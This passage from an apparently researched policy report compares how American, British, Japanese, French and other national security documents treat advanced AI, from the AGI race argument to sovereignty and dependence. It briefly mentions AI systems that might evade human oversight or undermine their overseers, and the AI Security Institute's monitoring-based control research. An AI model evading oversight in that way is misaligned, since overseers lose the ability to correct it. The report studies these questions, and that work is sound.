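The proposal fitted the mood in Washington. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, described broad interest in both parties in outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI companies. But Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, opposed the idea. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI. They rejected a Manhattan Project for AGI because they expected rivals to resist a US attempt to get superintelligence first, and thought they might sabotage it. Schmidt still wanted the country to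 compete in AI, especially in chips and military applications.

### The race argument in premises

The commission's recommendation is the conclusion of an argument that the recommendation itself does not spell out. The best-known full version appeared five months earlier, in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*. The resemblance does not prove that the commissioners took the argument from him. It goes roughly like this:

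1. AGI is near.
2. The first country to have it will gain a decisive advantage over the others.
3. China seeks it, or soon will.
4. The American state must therefore drive its development.

Aschenbrenner made the main case for the first premise. He compared GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student. He attributed the improvement to more computing power for training, algorithms that got more out of the same computing power, and the removal of what he called hobbles, for example by turning a model that could only chat into an agent that could use tools. He estimated that the first two each contributed roughly a threefold gain a year. If all three continued, he expected a second jump of about the same size by 2027, which would produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher. The argument is weakest where it infers abilities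 from inputs, since computing power could keep growing on trend for years while each increase improved the models less.

Aschenbrenner's version of AGI is also easier to reach than the commission's. His is a system that can do an AI researcher's job, and it might still be worse than the best surgeon, judge or novelist at theirs. The commission's definition requires a system to beat the sharpest minds at everything, which is close to what most authors mean by superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's date for AGI is therefore not an estimate of when the commission's version will arrive.

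He supported the second premise by arguing that once AI could do AI research, a company could run millions of copies of it day and night, and they might make ten years of progress in a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, and a country that had it even a year or two before its rivals could develop weapons they could not counter. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with perhaps two or three decades' lead in technology destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own.

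Helberg's remark about the balance of power and a good deal of history support a milder version of the same premise. But a shift in the balance of power can take decades, which leaves the second country time to catch up. A crash programme is justified only if the advantage is large and quick enough for the winner to use it before the loser also has AGI. NSCAI did not need to claim this, because a country can gain from leading in many uses of AI even without a decisive moment. CNAS (2026), an August report on AGI and US-China relations, leaves the matter more open than Aschenbrenner did. It examines how either country might gain or lose influence as the technology develops, and follows their choices through several phases, from a world where neither has AGI to one where both do. It recommends preparing both to compete with China and to cooperate where possible.

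The third premise comes in two versions. Aschenbrenner's was largely a prediction. He thought that China's leaders had not yet understood what was coming, but that they would, and could then build power stations and data centres very quickly and steal American model weights and algorithms. The commission's "neck and neck" finding suggested that China was already in the race. That claim is much easier to check, and specialists dispute it. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), for example, a Brookings Institution fellow told a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Aschenbrenner's prediction could still prove correct if Chan is right, but it is a poor basis for urgency unless one can say when China would change its goal.

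The fourth step does not follow from the other three. A government that accepted those three could still leave AGI development to private companies, as the second Trump administration's AI Action Plan largely did. It could also focus on keeping chips and secrets from China, or try to negotiate limits. The case for a state programme also requires the claim that companies on their own would be too slow, too vulnerable to theft or too dangerous to trust with AGI.

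Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the main AGI effort by 2027 or 2028, mainly because he thought no start-up could keep its secrets from Chinese intelligence and because he did not want a private firm to command superintelligence. The commission's recommendation resembles his conclusion, but its two steps, contracts and priority for supplies, address slow development and do little about secrecy or private control. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the subject, having just founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

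Treating AGI as a race also assumes that whoever builds it will be able to control it. Aschenbrenner considered control an unsolved but solvable problem, and argued that a comfortable American lead would give researchers more time to work on it. The commission's definition of AGI and its two proposed steps do not cover this problem.

### The China commission after 2024

The commission no longer puts a Manhattan Project for AGI first among its recommendations. It held six public hearings in 2025 and heard 50 expert witnesses, according to USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), which the commissioners adopted unanimously that November. The report makes 28 recommendations and marks ten as priorities, the first of which is a single agency for export controls and sanctions. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* describes none of the ten as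 an AGI programme, but the second is in a classified annex, and the public was told only that it concerns competition with China in advanced technologies, including AI. The annex could contain a new or revised AGI proposal.

The commission made the same style of argument again, this time about quantum computing. It asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 and warned that if China got quantum computing first, the strategic consequences could be irreversible, which is almost the same as the second premise of the AGI argument. On AI chips, it proposed that American companies stop selling controlled chips to Chinese customers and rent out access to them through the cloud instead. Renting lets the companies see who is using the chips and cut them off, which they can't do after a sale.

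In March 2026 the USCC's research working group published *Two Loops*, a paper that makes a single race to AGI look less important. It repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a box of key concepts, but its argument is about factories. Chinese manufacturers collect data as they use AI, and openly available models make this easier because they need less computing power to run well. The data can then improve the next round of industrial AI. If this is right, China could build a lasting advantage in the physical economy even if American limits on training chips succeed. A country that won the race to AGI as Aschenbrenner described it could still fall behind in the physical economy, at least for a while.

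The 2026 report, published on 18 November, continues in this direction. Its AI chapter is about China's attempt to control the whole chain of production "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), an article in Chinese on the report's 30 recommendations, describes two on AI and chips:

- Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before anyone could use them in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data. Developers would have to disclose more about where a model came from.
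- Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale does not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs, including capacity for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC story, reports the commission's findings that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still trailed Nvidia, and that the gap in available computing power remained significant, mainly because of American export controls. This is more specific than the commission's "neck and neck" assessment of two years earlier, which covered many technologies at once. The commissioners also found that the Chinese armed forces were actively trying to get Nvidia's best chips. That is evidence of a military interest in AI, which hardly anyone disputes, but the article mentions no AGI programme,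 and the finding doesn't show whether the army wants AGI.

The commission picks new research topics every year and never withdrew the 2024 recommendation, so the different focus of its later reports should not be read as a change of mind. Schriver and Kuiken, who spoke to Axios about the AGI proposal in February 2025, were chair and vice chair when the 2026 report came out. The later reports suggest that the commissioners found more to recommend on chips, data and Chinese models, where they had detailed evidence, than on AGI, where they had published little in 2024.

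### What became law

NSCAI attached draft bills and executive orders to its recommendations, which made it unusually easy for Congress to follow them. Congress began to do so even before the final report. The defence act that passed in January 2021 set up a task force on a national computing resource for AI researchers, an idea the commission supported, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot version three years later. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for US semiconductor manufacturing and related research. The commission had argued for this too, but it deserves only part of the credit because members of both parties had introduced similar bills in 2020. Congress provided far less than the $32 billion a year that the commission recommended for non-defence AI research.

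The Manhattan Project recommendation has had much less success. President Trump borrowed the comparison in November 2025 for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme whose stated purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI. Some chip policy has moved in the commission's direction. Around the time of the 2026 report, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and members of both parties were pressing for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the push in Congress to a scandal at Nvidia, and it might have happened without any commission.

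The clearest law on AGI is Section 1535 of the defence authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year. It began as U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced on 31 July 2025. The bill proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. According to Congress Docket's *S. 2604*, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead it, with the vice chiefs of the services and several under secretaries as members. In December, negotiators from the two chambers published a compromise that called it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported. The committee's duties still covered AGI.

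The FY2026 NDAA became law on 18 December 2025. The Secretary of Defense had to establish its AI steering committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee must meet every quarter, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Lawfare lists the committee's tasks as forecasting AI's development, assessing adversaries' progress, analysing the threats, writing policies to reduce the risks, and planning for advanced systems such as AGI.

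Congress has thereby asked the Pentagon to investigate how soon AGI might come and whether rivals are pursuing it, both of which the Manhattan Project recommendation more or less took for granted. It has not asked the committee to build anything. Senior officials must also make policy on the evaluation, governance and risks of AGI as well as its adoption, according to a legal commentary on the act by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. Neither of the two steps of 2024 included this duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants more safeguards on AI, counts the committee among its policy wins, so a provision that could have come from the race argument also pleased people who worry about the race's consequences.

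Section 6601 of the act is closer to Aschenbrenner's concerns than to the commission's. It orders the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Aschenbrenner had wanted the state to guard the laboratories because he assumed that China would otherwise take their discoveries. Guidance falls far short of a government takeover, but it addresses the same vulnerability and does not depend on agreement about when AGI will arrive. The steering committee must send its report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

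## AI as both advantage and hazard: British reviews and strategies since 2021

Britain cannot expect to build the most powerful AI before the United States or China, and none of its recent governments has proposed to try. Between 2021 and 2025 they published two general security reviews, a defence review and a national security strategy, which mostly consider how a medium-sized country can benefit from a technology that foreign companies dominate. In the same years Britain set up one of the first government bodies to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. The latest strategy features this body prominently but does not mention loss of control, one of the main dangers it studies. Ministers and the head of MI5 have since discussed this risk in public.

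### Three reviews before the strategy

Boris Johnson's government published its Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy in March 2021. The review's first objective was strategic advantage through science and technology, and AI was one of several technologies that ministers hoped would make Britain a "science and tech superpower" by 2030. The government would decide whether to own each technology, collaborate on it with allies or buy access to it. The main sum for defence research was £6.6 billion over four years, for all technologies. In a separate defence paper six days later, the government promised a military AI strategy and a centre to help the armed forces adopt AI.

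The Integrated Review attributed the danger mostly to rivals who might master new technologies first or write the rules for them. It also contained a more unusual passage on nuclear weapons. Britain promises not to use its nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that honour the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Johnson government reserved the right to review that promise if weapons of mass destruction, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", made it necessary, but did not name the technologies. The National AI Strategy, a mainly economic document published in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, was more explicit. It said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

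Rishi Sunak's government updated the Integrated Review on 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. It did so mainly because Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the £5 billion of new defence money went largely to munitions and the nuclear programme. Ministers still saw AI chiefly as a source of advantage, but they also announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In April they gave the taskforce £100 million to build British capability and get safe models into wide use.

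In May 2023 leading researchers and company heads warned that AI might cause human extinction, and over the following months the taskforce turned to testing the most advanced models for dangers. It became the AI Safety Institute, which the government launched at its AI Safety Summit that November, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. The British body that works most directly on loss of control therefore began partly as a way to make the country more competitive.

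Keir Starmer's government published the Strategic Defence Review on 2 June 2025. Three outside reviewers led it: former NATO head Lord Robertson, retired general Richard Barrons and Russia specialist Fiona Hill. They saw AI mainly as a way to find targets, make decisions and adapt faster than an enemy, and saw the main danger as an enemy doing the same. They drew heavily on the war in Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their drones and software.

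This review led to more money for AI than the earlier two. The Ministry of Defence is to spend at least 10% of its equipment budget on novel technologies and £4 billion on autonomous systems, including drones. It will also build a Digital Targeting Web, meant to connect the forces' weapons and use AI to speed up decisions about what to attack. A Defence Investment Plan was meant to prioritise these and other projects. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy reported that the ministry had still not published the plan, and that the minister overseeing the work had acknowledged it was late.

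### What the June 2025 strategy expects from AI

The UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) discusses AI at greater length than the American strategy published six months later. Its boldest claim about AI, in a paragraph on competition between states, is that the frontrunners in science and technology "could achieve technological predominance", especially if they gain a first-adopter advantage in promising fields such as "transformative AI". The strategy does not define this term, which researchers often use for AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI might not meet some definitions of AGI.

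The claim resembles the premise in the American race argument that the first country to have AGI will gain a decisive advantage. But the British version is about adopting the technology, which a country can do without inventing it. Britain could do well with American models if most of the benefit goes to countries that use AI early across their economies and public services. If most of it goes to whoever owns the best model, Britain's position would depend on the owner's terms. The government does not try to settle which is more likely, but its plans make some provision for both.

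Ministers accept that complete independence in AI will not always be possible. They want a baseline of British capability, including a new Sovereign AI Unit and at least 20 times as much government-controlled computing power by 2030. They expect this government-controlled computing to be the smallest part of the computing available in Britain, but it is meant to let the government direct computing to national priorities quickly and without needing anyone's permission. For everything above the baseline, Britain would depend on partners, particularly the United States, and offer them research and expertise in exchange. This is close to the 2021 choice between owning, collaborating and buying access, but ministers now admit more plainly that Britain will own little of the capability itself.

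In the strategy's next paragraph, after the one on transformative AI, the government says that new chemical and biological weapons may appear and spread, and that a wider range of hostile groups will be able to get some of the technologies it lists. It does not attribute the new weapons to AI, although readers who know that the AI Security Institute tests whether models help people make such weapons will probably see a connection. Engineering biology, which the strategy names alongside AI and quantum computing in the previous paragraph, could equally be the cause.

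In the section on resilience, ministers promise more than £1 billion for a network of National Biosecurity Centres to defend against "biological incidents, accidents and attacks". They also want to prepare for pandemics and for threats to food supplies from climate change. A British security strategy can evidently cover dangers that no enemy intends. On AI, ministers promise in the same section to prepare for emerging risks, but they do not mention accidents or commit any money there.

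### The AI agenda and the search for loss of control

The government divides its national security agenda for AI into three parts. The first is to build capacity, which includes data, research, talent, regulation and AI Growth Zones, where companies get help with planning permission and electricity for data centres. The government plans, for example, a 100-megawatt data centre at Culham in Oxfordshire that could grow to 500 megawatts. The second is to speed up adoption in the public and private sectors and in defence. An adoption fund would support new AI products, and ministers want a market in independent checks on AI systems.

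The third part is to understand the security risks, mainly by maintaining the AI Security Institute and helping it attract and keep staff. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, would also do more work on AI. This part also includes other aims, such as managing economic disruption and unlocking opportunities. The government commits mainly to studying the risks, and doesn't say what it would do if the institute found that a model was too dangerous to release.

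Ministers call the institute a "central plank" of their approach and the world's largest government team working on AI security. They discuss it under "asymmetric advantage", their term for specialities that give Britain an edge over larger competitors and make it more valuable to its allies. The label makes some sense, because few governments can test advanced models as well as the institute can, and other countries want the results. It also gives ministers who care little about catastrophic risks a reason to keep funding the institute. But if the institute exists partly to please allies, it may find it awkward to publish bad news about their companies' models.

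The strategy contains no reference to loss of control, AGI, superintelligence or AI systems that act against their users' intentions. These passages come closest:

- The section on resilience promises "new measures to anticipate and prepare for risks" from scientific developments in fields such as AI or biology. It adds that these risks could interact with other threats.
- The account of technological competition predicts that international regulations and safety standards will struggle to keep pace with innovation.
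- The AI agenda includes the work on security risks described above.
- The conclusion asks the private sector to help ensure that "human security remains at the forefront of AI". Diplomats use "human security" for the safety of people, as distinct from states, but ministers do not explain what they mean by it here.

All of these are broad enough to cover loss of control. The first is the most useful because it commits the government to prepare even when there is no enemy. But an official could carry out the whole strategy without considering what to do about an AI system that people could no longer stop.

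### From Safety to Security

The government had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the strategy. The official reason, quoted by the House of Lords Library, was to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. He also announced that it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study the criminal use of AI. He defended the narrower remit by saying the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

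Critics doubted that so little had changed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organization, objected to the exclusion of bias, which can harm people through systems already in use. Others thought Britain was trying to please the US government. Three days before the announcement, the US Vice President, JD Vance, had told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States had also both declined to sign the summit's joint statement. That statement was mostly about inclusivity and sustainability, according to the Library, so Britain's refusal is weak evidence that it had lost interest in catastrophic risks.

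The institute's later work supports the government's account as far as loss of control is concerned. At the start of 2026 the institute had two programmes on it:

- The control team designs and tests procedures meant to stop an AI system from undermining the people in charge of it. In one kind of procedure, a second AI system monitors the first and flags suspicious behaviour, which a person then examines.
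- The alignment team funds research on getting systems to do what people intend. It looks for methods that need little human supervision, because people will not be able to check everything that advanced systems do.

The critics were right that the government had dropped bias, which it did openly. "Security" may still be a misleading name for the rest of the work, because it suggests an attacker, while much of the control and alignment research is about systems that go wrong without one.

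The institute also has no statutory basis, though the government said in January 2025 that it intended to give it one. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A year after the January announcement, ministers had not published a bill to introduce them. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, told MPs in December 2025 that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one large law. Without legislation, the institute depends on companies to let it test their models before release.

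### What officials said elsewhere

On 16 October 2025, four months after the strategy, Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, included loss of control over AI in his annual speech on threats to Britain. Most of what he said about AI concerned people who misuse it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he described terrorists using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and hostile states using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks. He also raised a possible future danger, that autonomous AI systems "may evade human oversight and control".

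McCallum called himself a tech optimist and said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. He said AI might never "mean" any harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. This was an unusual argument for the head of MI5, which mostly investigates people because of what they intend to do. He did not estimate how likely such harm was, and he described no work on the risk beyond saying that MI5, GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and the AI Security Institute were thinking about it. The speech is good evidence that MI5 considered the risk worth raising in public, but it does not show that the service had found a specific danger.

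On 5 November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson answered a peer's question about the speech. In his reply, republished on Parallel Parliament's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said that the misuse of AI or loss of control over it "poses serious risks", and that the Home Office was working with intelligence agencies and technical bodies to make systems less likely to depart from their operators' intentions. One of these bodies was the AI Security Institute, which he first called by its former name, the AI Safety Institute.

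Lord Hanson also cited the June strategy as part of the government's response. He said that through it and a separate AI action plan, Britain was investing in "sovereign, high-assurance AI for defence and critical infrastructure" and testing advanced models for harmful abilities. This is a generous reading of the strategy, which does not mention loss of control, the danger he was asked about. The claim has some basis, because the strategy keeps the institute going and the institute tests for that danger. But most of the investment he described would make AI more useful and increase British ownership of it, and a British-owned system could still escape its operators' control.

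Two days later Baroness Lloyd, answering for the science department, went further on how powerful AI might become. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another page with the same title, records that she was asked whether the government had assessed the risk of superintelligent AI to national security. She replied that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". She said the institute's subjects included AI help with chemical and biological weapons, crimes such as fraud, and loss of control.

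Baroness Lloyd's answer made the connection between AI and new weapons that the strategy had not made. The peer had asked a yes-or-no question, but she did not say whether a risk assessment existed and instead described the body that gathers evidence for one. The commitment to take AGI seriously was not new, since the Johnson government had used much the same language in 2021.

Ministers had been working on loss of control before the strategy came out. Since autumn 2023 the science department has had a Central AI Risk Function, which works with the institute to reduce AI risks, including this one. The government also paid the research organization RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control emergencies. In its report, published on 30 July 2025, five weeks after the strategy, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control, how to detect it and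 when to raise the alarm. The strategy therefore probably omitted loss of control for some reason other than ignorance.

In July 2026, the Foreign Secretary, Yvette Cooper, wrote in an article for the think tank Chatham House that AI might become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade". She said countries had reached agreement on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima, and that "we cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent". Bloomberg's preview of the article, published in The Star as *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK's Cooper warns*, put her warning in the context of Anthropic's decision to limit the initial release of its Mythos model for fear that people would use it to find weaknesses in computer systems.

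Cooper's comparison is mainly about weaponization. She says people looked at Hiroshima and asked what would happen if the bomb "fell into the wrong hands". A nuclear weapon does nothing until someone decides to use it, so the comparison is less helpful for thinking about a system that acts on its own. The history is also more discouraging than she suggests. Although Hiroshima had made the danger clear, the first proposals for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968.

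Cooper was more hopeful about diplomacy than ministers had been in the June 2025 strategy. They had predicted less scope for international agreement on controls over science and technology, although they also called work towards agreed rules vital. Cooper argued that the world could enjoy the benefits of frontier technologies only with enough consensus on safety. She believed Britain was well placed to lead efforts to build that consensus because it had hosted the 2023 summit. If she is right, much of what ministers hope to gain from AI depends on an international safety agreement, and the strategy's three-part agenda contains no plan for reaching one.

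### The Joint Committee's review

Parliament could have asked about all this through the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which took evidence from June 2025 to January 2026, a period that included McCallum's speech and both ministerial answers. The committee's March 2026 report touches on AI in fewer than a dozen of its 164 paragraphs. It does not mention the AI Security Institute or loss of control, or examine the strategy's three-part AI agenda or its claim about transformative AI.

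Where AI does appear, the committee mostly treats it as something Britain needs or something China might exploit. Witnesses said Britain should develop its own capabilities, including autonomous weapons and "adversarial" AI, in which two AI agents train each other to do new things. The committee considered Britain strong in AI talent, but one witness, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, said nobody understood where the skills shortages were. The committee also noted the potential for misinformation and misuse of data through DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. It recommended that when ministers sign new international agreements, they publish an account of how they have dealt with security risks, including "AI-enabled harms".

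Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist, told the committee that sovereignty in AI could mean the ability to "develop, host, understand, test and govern" systems. On that definition, a country that owned a model but could not understand or govern it would not be fully sovereign, and the institute's research would count as a sovereign capability. This evidence could have led to a discussion of control, but the committee instead took up the general problem of defining a sovereign capability. A minister had confirmed that the government had no agreed written definition, and the committee asked for one that included different levels of sovereignty.

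The committee also knew about McCallum's annual speeches. In a footnote on how the government informs the public about threats, it cites what appears to be the October 2025 speech, but doesn't mention his remarks on AI. It had reasons to be selective, since the strategy covers subjects ranging from undersea cables to nuclear weapons. The committee also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of others, such as the Commons science committee, which had questioned Kendall about AI legislation.

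The science department, which is responsible for the institute, refused to send a minister to the final evidence session, arguing that each department should answer for the technology in its own field. Kendall later agreed to appear, but she and the committee could not find a date before the report came out.

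## AI in the strategies of Japan, Germany, France, India and other states

Japan, France, Germany, India, South Korea, Canada and Australia are in roughly the same position as Britain. Their armed forces and companies want to use advanced AI, but American or Chinese firms build most of it. Most of these countries' security documents treat AI as a weapon, an industry and a source of dependence on foreign suppliers. Very few treat it as a danger in itself, and those that do give the subject little space.

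### Japan

Japan's cabinet approved its current National Security Strategy on 16 December 2022, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan's Security Policy* (2026). OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks earlier. The chapters on Japan's interests, threats and objectives in the Government of Japan's *National Security Strategy of Japan* (2022) do not mention AI, but they list "leadership struggles over advanced technologies" among the country's security challenges and accuse some states of stealing research for military use.

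The 2022 strategy aims for a self-reliant economy and "ultimately the indispensability" of Japanese technologies. The reasoning is that other countries will hesitate to coerce a supplier they cannot replace. Japanese firms already have some of this protection as suppliers of the chemicals used to make computer chips.

Japan began revising its national security strategy and two subordinate defence documents in April 2026. Adnkronos' *Japan Begins Debates on Revision of 3 Key Security Documents* (2026) reported that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had raised new issues, including massed drones and AI. In September the Defence Ministry published its analysis of the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, concluding that Japan's forces must not fall behind the speed of American military decisions, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of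 AI Use* (2026). Defence ministries rarely worry in public about keeping up with an ally, but the concern makes sense because Japanese officers would be of little help in a joint operation if they took hours over a decision that Americans make in minutes.

Jiji Press' *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines* reported on 26 November that the government is likely to adopt the revised documents in mid- to late December 2026. The day before, officials had shown the ruling party an outline of the sections on economic security. Jiji's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reported that Japan will aim to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China and to rely less on foreign AI. According to the outline, diplomacy and defence will depend on economic and technological strength. The outline also includes plans for heavy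 investment in automated driving and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, and repeats the 2022 aim of making Japan indispensable.

The planned revision applies similar reasoning to minerals, energy and food. In those areas the concern is reliance on China, according to The Star's *As Japan looks to strengthen its defences and security strategy* (2026). For AI, Japan relies most on American suppliers.

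On 27 November the Defence Ministry published a separate Defense AI Vision. Its central rule is that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", as translated in The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). The ministry wants AI to sort radar and satellite data, strengthen cyber defence and predict what supplies units will need. One reason is that the population is shrinking, so the forces must do more with fewer people.

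The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026) describes the rules on supervision in more detail. The defence ministry expects to use AI agents that connect to several systems and carry out a series of tasks with limited authority. It doesn't think checking their output is enough, so people must also set an agent's purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it according to the risk, and be able to intervene. Testing must continue after a system enters service, with regular re-evaluation and a return to an earlier version if necessary. The ministry also repeats that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

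In the vision, the ministry wants to decide for itself when to update, stop or replace an AI system, even one that an outside company provides. Before signing a contract, officials should check that they can take their data and specifications elsewhere when it ends. 日本時事新聞 quotes the ministry as saying that autonomy "does not mean making everything at home".

Such terms would protect Japan if a company raised its prices or dropped a product, but would help much less if the company's own government banned the export. The vision sets no budget or timetable for building alternatives. The ministry leaves both to a later implementation plan, which will also have to specify when a person can intervene during a mission.

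### France

In March 2025, as France prepared to update its National Strategic Review, the defence committee of the lower house questioned the minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, about what AI and cyber security meant for the update (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 55*, 2025). France updated the review in July 2025. In *National Strategic Review 2025*, written for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, Leblanc (2025) criticized the updated review's "conceptual vagueness". The committee was still using the review as a reference in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 71*, 2026).

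The French government's *Revue nationale stratégique 2025* (2025) identifies Russia as the main threat and a major war in Europe by 2030 as the main scenario. President Macron lists AI first among the technologies behind a current "technological revolution". The review says that AI has become "a force of transformation (targeting and the conduct of strikes)" in military use, and that states and other groups are using it more in hybrid campaigns, which combine military pressure with tactics such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The government expects AI to have a levelling effect, since weaker attackers can now do things that only strong ones could before.

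On the industrial side, the French government says Europeans must struggle to stay in the technological race "at the heart of the Sino-American rivalry". It wants to catch up, create large European companies, export French technology and promote French and European standards. These aims are more modest than the American goal of having the world's most powerful AI, but they are still competitive.

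The review gives more space to dependence. It names companies that dominate advanced technology, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Huawei, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It does not suggest that depending on the American companies is safer than depending on the Chinese ones. It says that customers become dependent on the largest platforms, which could also manipulate people by choosing what they see. An earlier passage on the economy as a weapon is fairly blunt for a document by an American ally, saying that export controls in China and the United States have both had a "systemic" impact.

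French officials seek independence selectively. Nicolas Roche, who heads the secretariat that coordinates defence and security policy for the Prime Minister, described a graded approach in a February 2026 talk. According to the summary in Chaire GESC's *Synthèse de conférence* (2026), he said the state should consider how sensitive the data are and how much control it needs, then weigh independence against cost and availability. The armed forces ministry made a similar choice in 2024, when it picked Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build its classified AI supercomputer.

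The French navy's own AI strategy, *Stratégie d’Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (2025), aims to gain and keep information superiority. It defines "man over the loop" as a person supervising machines that are accurate and autonomous enough to keep working independently. In Japan's Defense AI Vision, by contrast, AI supports human judgement and people make the decisions. The difference may be smaller at sea, where a ship has seconds to stop a missile, so a person can do little more than supervise.

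### Germany and India

Germany published its first National Security Strategy on 14 June 2023, under Chancellor Olaf Scholz. It treats AI as one of several technologies in which Germany wants technological and digital sovereignty, meaning the ability to use and shape them without relying too heavily on any one supplier. Reducing one-sided dependencies is a theme of the whole document, which appeared the year after Russia cut off most of its gas to Germany. The defence policy guidelines of November 2023 focused mainly on making the armed forces ready for war.

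Later German documents cover AI as an industry in more detail. The High-Tech Agenda of July 2025 made AI one of six key technologies and set a target of basing a tenth of economic output on AI by 2030. That November, Germany and France held a summit in Berlin on European digital sovereignty.

India had still not published a full national security strategy at the end of 2025, and none appears to have come out since. In 2024 General Anil Chauhan, then the country's most senior officer, questioned why people insisted on a written policy when India already had the processes and practices that make up a strategy. India's approach to AI therefore has to be read from defence ministry documents. In 2018 a defence task force recommended wide military use of AI, which led to a Defence AI Council under the defence minister. In July 2022 the ministry presented 75 AI products for the forces. Its 2024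 framework for evaluating trustworthy AI covers a military system's reliability, robustness, safety, security, transparency, fairness and protection of privacy.

India's civilian programme aims largely at self-reliance. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about 103 billion rupees. The mission subsidizes computing power and supports Indian companies that train their own models.

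### South Korea, Canada and Australia

South Korea's Defence Innovation 4.0 plan of 2023 is mostly about AI as a weapon. The defence ministry wants crewed and uncrewed systems to fight together, with the uncrewed ones controlled remotely at first, then partly autonomous and later fully autonomous. It needs the uncrewed systems partly because the number of young men available for conscription is falling quickly. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Japan now has the same goal.

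Canada's defence department published an AI strategy in March 2024 that aims to make the department and the armed forces "AI-enabled" by 2030. It identifies a risk that Canadian forces could lose the ability to work with allies who adopt AI faster. In December 2024 a civilian strategy set aside up to C$2 billion for computing power in Canada, so that researchers and companies would not have to rely entirely on foreign data centres.

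Australia renews its National Defence Strategy every two years. The 2024 edition depends heavily on AUKUS, the security partnership with Britain and the United States, which includes joint work on AI and autonomous systems. Australia's defence innovation agency uses the phrase "trusted autonomy" for machines that commanders can rely on. In *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*, the retired air marshal John Harvey argues that AI makes sovereign Australian capability more necessary. Developing AI with allies makes Australia less likely to have none, but it leaves the country reliant on them.

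### The four questions compared

The table shows how each country's main documents treat AI. It also covers defence or technology documents for countries with no recent strategy that discusses AI at length.

| State | Main documents | Weapon | Industry | Dependence | Danger in itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
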